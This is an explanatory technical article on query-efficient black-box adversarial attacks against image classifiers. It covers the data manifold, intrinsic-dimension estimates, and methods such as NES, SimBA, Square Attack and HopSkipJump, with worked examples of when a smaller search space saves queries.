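# Black-box adversarial attacks that use the low-dimensional structure of natural data to save queries

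## What does a black-box attacker see, and what is the data manifold?

In a black-box adversarial attack, the attacker looks for inputs that a machine learning model gets wrong, and can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see inside it. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. Each input sent takes time and often costs money, and an attacker who doesn't know where to search may need thousands of them. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to lower that number by exploiting the fact that natural images fill only a tiny, highly structured part of the space of all possible pixel arrays.

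An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that the model errs, although a person would still recognise what it shows. Let x be an image with correct class c*, and let p(c | x) be the probability that the model assigns to class c. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give two conditions on the perturbation δ, the change that the attacker adds to the image:

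argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition is that the most probable class is no longer the right one. The second is the norm bound, which keeps the change small. With p = ∞ it limits the largest change to any pixel value, and with p = 2 it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the most common bound is 8/255 with p = ∞, so no colour value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 12.2, so an attack can satisfy a bound in one norm while breaking a bound in the other.

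An untargeted attack succeeds when the model returns any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the model must return one particular wrong class. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, that is one of 999 wrong classes. An unrestricted attack has no norm bound, so the attacker may change the lighting of a scene or the hair colour of a face by any amount, as long as the image looks natural and its true class stays the same. No formula captures that requirement, so people have to judge whether an image meets it.

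### What the victim model returns

The model under attack is called the victim model, and a query is one input sent to it plus the answer it returns. A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute its gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the error grows fastest. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries or search without it.

A score-based attack uses the probabilities or scores that the victim model assigns to the classes, while a label-only attack gets only the name of the winning class. Almost any change to the image shifts the scores a little, so each query gives some hint about whether the change helped. The label, however, stays the same until the image crosses the boundary between two classes.

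In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) add an intermediate case, common among commercial services, in which the victim returns scores for only the few most likely classes. They found only one published attack designed for this case. They adapted a strong score-based attack to a victim that reveals only its top class and that class's score, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. A label-only method, which ignores the score, mostly outperformed the adapted attack. More detailed output reduces the number of queries only if an attack uses it well, and the same caution applies to knowledge about the data.

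Query limits vary too. A service may cap the rate of requests or charge for each one, and a long run of odd inputs may arouse suspicion. An attacker can query without limit if the model is on their own machine inside an encrypted enclave, which is hardware that runs the model while hiding its parameters. An attacker with no query access can only try a transfer attack, which means constructing the adversarial example on a surrogate model they own and hoping that the victim model makes the same mistake.

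### How researchers measure an attack

For attacks under a norm bound, researchers usually fix the bound and a maximum number of queries, called the query budget, and run the attack on images that the victim classifies correctly. They report the success rate, which is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the budget, and the mean or median number of queries. A few hard images can make the mean much larger than the median. If five attacks take 100, 100, 200, 300 and 9,300 queries, the mean is 2,000 and the median is 200. Researchers often count only successful attacks, which makes a method that fails on hard images seem to need fewer queries, so query counts are hard to interpret without the success rate.

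Label-only attacks need a different measure. According to Suya and colleagues, they usually start from a reference image that already has the wrong label the attacker wants, then reduce its distance from the original. Because the attacker has the desired label from the start, the useful measure is the size of the perturbation that remains after a fixed number of queries.

Unrestricted attacks have no bound to report against, and researchers turn to measures of image similarity:

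- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a trained network and measures the distance between its internal activations, with weights that researchers fitted to human judgements; lower means more alike.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It takes features from a standard network called Inception, describes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features, and computes ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½); lower means more alike.

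None of them tests whether the true class of the image has survived the change.

### The manifold hypothesis

A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. Almost every choice of those numbers yields static. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that natural data lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, whose dimension is much lower than that of the input space. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it.

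For example, *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, an artificial dataset of 64 × 64 grey images, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each image has 4,096 values, but images of the same shape differ only in the shape's size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The images of the heart therefore form a four-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space.

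For photographs, nobody knows the list of controls, or whether a fixed list exists. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) concede that the manifold hypothesis is controversial for natural images and repeat two observations in its favour. Every photograph has close neighbours, reached by small changes in brightness or contrast, and randomly drawn pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. The second observation shows only that natural images are rare, not that they form a smooth surface.

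### How many dimensions do natural images have?

The classical way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count neighbours. If points lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, the number within distance r of a given point grows as r^d: doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. Pope and colleagues use an estimator built on this fact. With T_j(x) as the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour in the dataset, the estimate at x is

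d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]⁻¹

In high dimensions the k neighbours all sit at nearly the same distance, so the ratios approach 1, the logarithms approach 0 and the inverse becomes large. Averaged over whole datasets, with k between 3 and 20, the method gave these figures:

| Dataset | Contents | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 13 |
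| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 23 |
| CelebA | faces | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 37 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 | 43 |

The estimated dimension of ImageNet is at least 3,500 times smaller than the number of values in a picture. These estimates are probably too low. In the same paper, Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on pictures from an image generator whose output depends on 128 numbers. When ten of those numbers could vary, the estimates were near 10 for some image classes. When all 128 could vary, the estimates were only 20 to 32. (The true dimension is at most 128 and may be lower.) They also added noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10 and got estimates of 136 to 197. The likely cause is a shortage of samples. Salvatore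 and colleagues point out that a related neighbour-based method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) also shows that two common estimators, tested on 5,000-point samples from balls of known dimension, fall further short as the true dimension rises.

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates the dimension using a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the network's correction to a noisy image points straight back to it. Collecting many of these corrections around one image and counting the independent directions gives the number of ways to leave the manifold. Subtracting that from the number of pixels gives the manifold's dimension. On artificial images with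 100 degrees of freedom, the method returned 98 and 100, whereas neighbour counting returned 34 to 40. On MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while neighbour counting gave 13 to 14 for the whole dataset.

The newer estimates have problems too. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also used denoising networks and estimated averages of about 130 dimensions for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, but the results depended strongly on the type of network. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, 2025) has since proved the formula behind these estimates correct under realistic assumptions, which leaves errors in the trained network as a source of disagreement. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), eight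 estimators gave values from 8 to 85 dimensions for the MNIST digit 1.

The exact estimates are therefore not very reliable, but the finding that images have far fewer dimensions than pixel values is more reliable. If the ImageNet estimate were too low by a factor of ten, roughly the discrepancy on MNIST, the images would have about 430 dimensions, which is still about 350 times fewer than their pixel values.

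### On the manifold and off it

The unit circle is a one-dimensional manifold in the two-dimensional plane. At the point (1, 0), the tangent direction runs along the circle and is (0, 1), while the normal direction is at right angles to it and is (1, 0). Moving along the circle is an on-manifold change. A step of 0.1 in the normal direction is an off-manifold change and ends 0.1 away from the circle. A straight step of 0.1 in the tangent direction ends at (1, 0.1), only about 0.005 away from the circle. On curved surfaces in general, a short tangent step ends off the surface by a distance that grows with the square of the step's length.

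Rotating an object slightly in an image is close to a tangent step along the manifold, while adding random noise to the pixels is almost entirely a normal step, perpendicular to it. *Hard-label Manifolds* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier work by David Stutz and colleagues in describing regular adversarial examples as leaving the manifold and on-manifold ones as generalization errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that could have come from the data. Researchers disagree about whether query-saving attacks produce images that lie near the manifold.

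An attacker who searches only along the manifold has far fewer directions to try, but gives up most of the inputs that would fool the victim. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. The count was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and about 10 by the same measure for natural images of one class. The region that a classifier confidently labels "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction of the input space, and hardly any of the images in it look like cats.

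### What the attacker has to own

Nobody has the data manifold itself. The attacker works with an estimated manifold, which can take several forms:

- The span of sample images is the set of all weighted sums of pictures that the attacker has collected.
- Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a sample of images varies most, in order of importance.
- An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it.
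- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a second network that tries to tell them from real ones.
- A normalizing flow is an invertible network that links images to codes from a simple random distribution, with codes as long as the images themselves.
- A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise to images and can then turn pure noise into a picture step by step.

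The first two are flat, and a flat space may need many more dimensions than the curved surface it contains. In an extreme example from Stanczuk and colleagues, a curve winds through a 100-dimensional space. The curve has dimension one, but a method based on principal components estimated 98. Networks can follow curves, but their codes may still be much longer than the intrinsic dimension. For example, according to Kamkari and colleagues, the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, reduces the 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 picture to 16,384.

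All these forms require images that resemble the victim's training data, or a model that someone else has already trained on such images. Theory suggests that the number of images needed can be large. Koulakis and Seibold cite a result by Christopher Genovese and colleagues on recovering a d-dimensional manifold from n slightly noisy samples. In the worst case, even the best method's error shrinks only as n^(−2/(2+d)), up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension d, not on the number of pixels. Halving the error takes 4 times as many samples when d is 2, and about 16,000 times as many when d is 26, the lowest estimate for ImageNet. Natural images may be easier than the worst case, and nobody can check the constants in such bounds on real data.

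An attacker with a model of the data therefore knows more than one in the pure black-box setting, where queries are the only source of information. Suya and colleagues classify this extra knowledge by the amount of data and its overlap with the victim's training distribution, and they classify a downloaded model by the data it was trained on. Most attacks in their survey that train a generator assume complete overlap. They found no attack designed for ample data that overlaps only partly, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case, since similar pictures are easy to gather and the victim's training data are usually private. The extra knowledge also complicates comparisons between attacks. When they gave an older attack the same surrogate models as a newer one, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

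## How do attacks search without gradients or a model of the data?

An attacker who has no model of the data can still use the victim model's outputs, either to estimate the model's gradient or to test changes to the input and keep the ones that help. Researchers use such attacks as gradient-free baselines. An attack that uses an estimated manifold saves queries only if it needs fewer than these baselines.

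### Estimating the gradient from scores

Let L(x) be a loss that rises as the victim's confidence in the correct class falls, for example −log p(c* | x). An attacker who knew the gradient of L would repeatedly move the image a short way along it until the label changed. Without the gradient, the attacker can estimate one entry of it by nudging a single pixel value, querying the victim, and dividing the change in L by the size of the nudge. Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, takes images of 268,203 values, so a full estimate requires 268,204 queries (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, *Prior Convictions*, 2018).

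It is cheaper to nudge all the values at once in a random direction u. With q random directions and a small step σ, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ_{i=1}^{q} [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x) ] / σ · uᵢ

The fraction is the slope of the loss along uᵢ. Multiplying uᵢ by this slope reverses it if the loss falls in that direction. For small σ the slope is close to g·u, where g is the true gradient. If the entries of u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (g·u)u approaches g as the number of draws grows. With few draws an error remains, because each u also points partly in directions perpendicular to g.

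For example, take L(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₄, whose gradient is (2, 1, 0, −1) everywhere. Let x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so that L(x) = 1, and let σ = 0.1. Attacks usually draw the entries of u from a normal distribution, but this example uses entries of +1 and −1, which also meet the condition and simplify the arithmetic.

| Direction u | L(x + σu) | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1.2 | 2 | (2, 2, −2, 2) |
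| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 1.4 | 4 | (4, 4, 4, −4) |
| (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.8 | −2 | (2, −2, −2, −2) |

The average of the first two rows is (3, 3, 1, −1). Its cosine with the true gradient is 0.91, so a short step along it raises the loss 91% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Averaging in the third row gives (8/3, 4/3, 0, −4/3), which points exactly along the gradient. This exact match is luck, because the three directions are perpendicular to each other and the loss happens not to change along the only remaining perpendicular direction. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a few hundred random directions miss most of the gradient.

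An attack can succeed even with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran a one-step attack on ImageNet images using a gradient in which a random 20% of the entries had the correct sign and the rest had random signs. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a two-sided version of the estimate, which they took from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimization methods that need no gradients:

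ĝ = 1/(2nσ) · Σ_{i=1}^{n} [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

Each direction now takes two queries. On the linear loss above, this formula gives the same slopes as the one-sided version. On a curved loss, the one-sided slope has an error proportional to σ, but the two-sided formula avoids this error because the curvature shifts both loss values by the same amount and cancels when they are subtracted. The attack then changes every pixel value by a fixed step η in the direction given by the sign of ĝ, cuts back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and repeats with new directions. A targeted attack estimates the gradient of the target class's probability.

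ZO-SignSGD, a general optimization method that Liu and colleagues published in 2019, also uses only the sign of each entry in a gradient estimate made from random directions. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) describes the NES attack as ZO-SignSGD with an added projection back into the norm bound. Taking signs suits a limit on the largest pixel change, because the best step on a linear loss then moves every value as far as the limit allows.

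### Bandits: keeping the estimate from step to step

NES discards its gradient estimate after each step and starts from nothing. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that processing the answers to its queries more cleverly would gain little. When there are far fewer queries than pixel values, the NES estimate is nearly as well aligned with the gradient as the least-squares estimate, which has the smallest variance among estimators that fit every answer exactly. The proof treats the gradient as completely unknown, so an attacker can do better by knowing something about it in advance.

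One such piece of knowledge is that the gradient changes little between steps. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, they measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack. Their own attack, Bandits, therefore keeps a running estimate v. In each round it moves the image a short way along v, draws one random direction u, and makes two queries on either side of v:

v ← v + η · [ L(x + κ(v + βu)) − L(x + κ(v − βu)) ] / (βκ) · u

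Here κ and β are small probe sizes and η sets how strongly the new answer counts. (This is the version for a bound on Euclidean length. For a bound on the largest pixel change, a different update keeps each entry of v between −1 and 1.)

On a linear loss, v cancels out of the difference, and the update adds 2η(g·u)u to v. Starting from v = 0 with the three directions in the table, v points along (1, 1, −1, 1) after one round, (3, 3, 1, −1) after two, and the exact gradient (2, 1, 0, −1) after three. Bandits thus builds the same sum as the one-shot estimate, but moves the image while doing so. The cosine of 0.9 indicates that the older terms are only slightly out of date on a real classifier.

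### Random search on scores

An attacker can also test changes directly, without a gradient. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) proposed one such method, SimBA, in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker fixes a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 and a step size α. In each round, the attacker picks an unused direction q at random and queries x + δ + αq, where δ is the perturbation so far. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries −αq, and discards q if that fails too. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average, because the first try often works.

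The directions are perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the changes add up, and T accepted changes of length α give a perturbation of length exactly √T·α. With the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 100 accepted changes give a perturbation of length 2. Halving the step allows four times as many changes within the same length.

In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. Another version uses wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. Guo and colleagues began with the coarsest eighth of these waves and added finer ones only after using them all. Against ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, 98% of the coarse waves lowered the probability of the correct class when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. However, for some images, coarse waves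 alone cannot produce an adversarial example within the budget.

SimBA fits in 20 lines of code, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still counts it as a strong baseline. According to *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), its weakness is that each change is small and the attack can't undo a bad one, because later directions never overlap with earlier ones.

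Their own attack makes large changes that later ones can overwrite. For a bound ε on the largest pixel change, Square Attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting a colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square window at a random position and, for each colour channel, a random sign. Set the perturbation inside the window to +ε or −ε accordingly.
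3. Query the victim and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
4. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise restore the window. Stop when the margin is negative, because the label is then wrong.

Each trial uses one query, and nearly every pixel value stays at the edge of what the bound allows. The windows shrink on a fixed schedule. With the published settings and a limit of 10,000 queries, they go from 50 × 50 pixels to 3 × 3 on a 224 × 224 image. When the bound is on Euclidean length, pixels can't vary independently, so the attack erases the perturbation in one window and uses the freed length in another.

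*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) searches for the signs of the gradient by divide and conquer. Its attack, SignHunter, gives every pixel value a sign and shifts the image by ε times those signs. It flips all the signs, then the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip unless the loss falls below the best value so far.

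On the four-dimensional loss with ε = 0.1, SignHunter starts at (+, +, +, +), where the loss is 1.2. Flipping all four signs gives 0.8 and flipping the first half gives 0.6, so SignHunter undoes both flips. Flipping the second half gives (+, +, −, −) and a loss of 1.4, the highest value within the bound. The search took only four queries because the third entry doesn't affect the loss, so the second half could flip as a block.

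If the loss is close to linear, then after about two queries per pixel value SignHunter is guaranteed to do at least as well as a one-step attack that uses the true gradient signs. For Inception v3 this takes 536,406 queries, far more than the 10,000 that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly allowed, so in practice the attack has to succeed with large blocks of pixel values.

### Searching with labels alone

A label-only attacker can't tell whether a small change helped, because the label usually stays the same. One solution is to compute a score from the labels. In their 2018 paper on limited queries, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and averaged how high the target class ranked in the victim model's output. The deeper an image is inside the target class, the more often it keeps that label under noise. The average can therefore replace the probability in NES, but each evaluation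 then takes many queries.

Other attacks work at the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image that the victim model already misclassifies and takes a random walk along the boundary towards the original image. At each step, the attack proposes a change that brings the image closer to the original, keeps it if the label is still wrong, and otherwise discards it and tries another. It adjusts the step size as it goes.

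Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, saw waste in the discarded steps, because a rejected step also reveals on which side of the boundary a point lies. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses both kinds of answer in a loop:

1. **Find the boundary.** Bisect the line between the current adversarial image and the original. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold. The search ends just on the adversarial side.
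2. **Estimate the normal.** Query B points at a small distance from the boundary point in random directions u_b, and record φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is 1/(B−1) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄)·u_b, where φ̄ is the average answer.
3. **Step.** Move along the estimated normal, away from the correct class. If the label turns out right again, halve the step until it is wrong.

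The normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line in the plane, with the wrong class on the right. Probes along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) return +1, and probes along (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) return −1. Multiplying each direction by its answer and adding the results gives (2.8, 0), which points straight across the boundary. Bisection stops slightly inside the adversarial region, where +1 is more common, and the term φ̄ corrects for this.

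The attack starts with 100 probes per round and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the round number, so that the estimate becomes more accurate as the image gets closer to the original. Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact normals and a smooth boundary, the loop converges to a point where the line back to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. Other boundary points besides the nearest one can also have this property, so a poor starting image may leave the attack with a larger perturbation than necessary.

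Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, search over directions from the original image. Let D(θ) be the distance from the original to the boundary along direction θ:

D(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ has a wrong label

The smallest perturbation lies along the θ that minimises D. Measuring D takes a bisection with tens of queries, and an earlier attack by Minhao Cheng and colleagues ran one for every direction it tried. Sign-OPT needs only one query to compare a slightly rotated direction θ + βu with θ. The attacker moves the distance D(θ) along the new direction and reads the label. The boundary is nearer in that direction if the label is wrong and farther if it is right. Averaging the directions u, with a plus sign for farther and a minus sign for nearer, approximates the gradient of D. The attack then moves θ against this average and measures D again by bisection.

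Sign-OPT only partly resembles ZO-SignSGD. It multiplies the whole vector u by the sign of each change in distance, so the sizes of u's entries still count, whereas ZO-SignSGD keeps only the sign of each entry at the end. Cheng and colleagues found that keeping the sizes made the search converge faster.

*ADBA* (2024) describes a label-only attack that also avoids measuring the exact position of the decision boundary along each direction. To compare two directions, it looks for any distance at which one fools the victim model and the other doesn't, and keeps the one that does.

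*GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) assumes that the boundary is almost flat near natural images. If it were perfectly flat, the normal would be the same at every boundary point, and the shortest path from the image to the boundary would run along it. Suppose the original image is at (0, 0), the attacker has found a boundary point at (1, 2), and the normal there is (1, 0). The known point is 2.24 away, but the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at distance 1. The attacker can calculate this point without further search, so most of the queries can go into estimating the normal. Real boundaries curve, so the attack repeats the estimate over several rounds, and the paper derives how best to divide the queries among them. Where the boundary bends sharply, the assumption fails and the calculated point may be far from the nearest one.

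### Baselines that already know something about images

If the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, and the victim model unscrambled them before classifying, the basic forms of NES, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT would perform as before, because their random directions treat all pixels alike. SimBA with single-pixel changes would also perform as before. Several other baselines would perform much worse, because they rely on neighbouring pixels acting together.

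The clearest case is a version of Bandits that stores v on a coarse grid of square tiles. Before each query, the attack enlarges the grid to full size, so all pixels in a tile receive the same value. Tiles with sides of k pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of k². Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested the idea by averaging true gradients within tiles, and found that the averages still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the originals, even with large tiles. They call the tiles a data-dependent prior, although an attacker needs no images to choose the grid.

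Square Attack's windows rest on a similar assumption, but Andriushchenko and colleagues justify it by the structure of the victim network. Convolutional networks process an image by sliding small filters across it, and a filter responds most when the change covers its whole field of view. Among patches of equal area, a square contains the most filter positions. A 6 × 6 patch contains 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, a 3 × 12 patch contains 10, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none. In their test on ResNet-50, replacing the squares with the same number of scattered pixels raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339. The test can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the images, because the network was trained on natural photographs, which shaped its filters.

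SignHunter is harder to classify. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly state that it uses no prior knowledge of the data, while Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as a search on a coarse grid that it gradually refines. The second description fits better, because 10,000 queries on Inception v3 only get SignHunter down to blocks of 33 consecutive values. If it starts with all signs equal, as the published pseudocode suggests, every perturbation within that budget consists of runs of values that share a sign. Whether such a run covers neighbouring pixels depends on the order in which the program lists the pixels, which is commonly row by row.

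SimBA's coarse waves also build in smoothness, and they work about as well as directions that an attacker has to learn. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) compares SimBA with four sets of directions: single pixels, DCT waves, principal components of images, and principal components of gradients from surrogate models. The gradient components clearly beat the single pixels and image components. The DCT waves matched the gradient components and sometimes did slightly better, even though constructing them requires no images or surrogate model.

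## When does a smaller search space save queries?

Tiles, square windows and coarse waves all leave the attacker with fewer directions to try. This saves queries only if the remaining directions contain enough of the victim's gradient. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this condition for a label-only attack built on HopSkipJump. However, an attack confined to fewer directions needs a larger perturbation.

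### How accurate is an estimate made from labels?

Suppose an image has m values and the attacker draws directions only from an n-dimensional subspace, the search space. Let S(x) be the score of the wrong class that the attacker wants minus the highest score of any other class. S is zero on the decision boundary and positive beyond it. Let g be the gradient of S at a boundary point x, and Pg its projection onto the search space. The captured share of the gradient is

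ρ = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

It equals 1 if the search space contains the whole gradient and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to it.

Much as in HopSkipJump, the attacker queries B points x + σu_b, records the answers as φ_b = ±1 (here +1 means the wanted class), and averages the products φ_b·u_b to get the estimate ĝ. The directions u_b have length 1 and now come only from the search space. Li and colleagues proved that, as the step σ shrinks towards zero, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient tends to

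E[cos(ĝ, g)] = c · ρ · √(B/n)

To see why, suppose first that the search space contains the whole gradient and that the directions u_b are mutually perpendicular. Let a_b be the component of the gradient's direction along u_b. For a tiny step, S rises exactly when a_b is positive, so φ_b is the sign of a_b. The sum of the B products φ_b·u_b has length √B and a component of Σ|a_b| along the gradient, so its cosine with the gradient is Σ|a_b| / √B. The squares of all n components add up to 1, so each |a_b| averages c/√n for some c near 1, and the expected cosine is c·√(B/n). If the search space contains only part of the gradient, the probes detect only the projection Pg, whose cosine with g is ρ.

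Li and colleagues place the factor c between 2/π and 1. Its exact value is 1 in one dimension and falls towards √(2/π) as the dimension grows, so c is about 0.8 for any search space of realistic size.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The gradient of S changes gradually near x: between two nearby points it changes by at most K times their distance, for some constant K.
2. The sampled directions are perpendicular to each other, so B can't exceed n.
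3. The vectors that span the search space are perpendicular and have length 1.

The attacker can always meet the third condition. The published algorithm draws random directions, which meet the second condition only approximately. The error is small for B = 100, because in a space of 9,408 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The proof also assumes that x is exactly on the boundary, whereas bisection stops slightly to one side.

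The first assumption is the doubtful one for deep networks. Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive inputs and set negative ones to zero. The scores of such a network are made of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where two pieces meet, so no constant K exists there. If all the probes stay within one piece, the gradient is constant and the formula is exact. The formula is therefore a local approximation, and its accuracy depends on how large the probes are relative to the pieces.

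For a finite step, Li and colleagues give a lower bound, which multiplies the limit by

2·(1 − w²)^((n−1)/2) − 1,  with w = Kσ / (2‖g‖)

In the formula for w, the denominator should contain ρ‖g‖ instead of ‖g‖, because only the projected gradient changes S to first order inside the search space. The bound is positive only if w is below about 0.003 in the full space of 150,528 dimensions, and below about 0.012 in a space of 9,408. With this correction and ρ = 0.5, probes can be about twice as large in the smaller space as in the full space. Larger probes help because image files store colour values in whole steps, which distorts very small probes.

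An attacker who sees scores can measure the size of each component a_b as well as its sign. The same argument gives a cosine of about ρ·√(B/n), without the factor c. Once the boundary has been found, an attacker with labels alone needs only about 1.6 times as many probes as one with scores to reach the same accuracy.

### The break-even condition

A search through the full space has n = m and ρ = 1, so its expected cosine is c·√(B/m). Since c is nearly the same for all large dimensions, the smaller space gives a better estimate only if

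ρ² > n/m

A smaller search space saves queries when the share of the gradient's squared length it captures (ρ²) exceeds its share of the dimensions (n/m). The cosine between the estimated and true gradients grows only with the square root of the number of queries B, so the smaller space needs ρ²·m/n times fewer queries to reach a given accuracy.

The loss 2x₁ + x₂ − x₄ from the previous section, with gradient (2, 1, 0, −1), shows both outcomes. Suppose the label changes once the loss rises by 0.6. The table gives the expected cosine after one label-only query at the boundary, and the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

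| Values the attacker may change | n/m | ρ² | Expected cosine | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Third and fourth | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Third only | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | none exists |

Searching only the first two values improves the estimate because they make up half the dimensions but hold 83% of the gradient's squared length. The estimate gets worse if the search is limited to the third and fourth values, which hold the other 17%.

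Li and colleagues report that a search space with a sixteenth of the dimensions of an ImageNet picture can capture half the gradient's length. With m = 150,528, n = 9,408, ρ = 0.5 and B = 100, the two cosines are

full space: 0.8 · √(100/150,528) ≈ 0.02

search space: 0.8 · 0.5 · √(100/9,408) ≈ 0.04

The cosine doubles, so it would take 400 probes in the full space to match 100 in the smaller one. The formula for the saving also gives 0.25 · 16 = 4. Li and colleagues state that the cosine increases to "around 0.06", but their own formula gives only 0.052 even with c = 1, the largest value they allow. The difference matters because the saving grows with the square of the cosine, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.06 would mean a ninefold saving.

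A smaller search space saves only the queries that estimate the gradient. Each round of the attack also uses queries to find the boundary and choose a step length, and a smaller search space doesn't reduce those. If a round needs 15 such queries, cutting the gradient queries from 400 to 100 reduces the total from 415 to 115, a factor of 3.6.

A random subspace saves no queries. Its captured share is about √(n/m), and substituting this into the formula gives c·√(B/m), the same as for the full space. This is because choosing a random subspace and then drawing random perpendicular directions within it gives the same distribution as drawing them from the full space.

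The choice of subspace matters because it determines ρ, which arguments based on dimension alone leave out. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) proposes searching in a well-chosen subspace because a limited number of random vectors lies more densely there than in the full space. The vectors are then more likely to surround the gradient direction symmetrically, which should improve the gradient estimate. But density alone can't explain the benefit, because random vectors lie just as densely in a random subspace of the same size, where the estimate doesn't improve.

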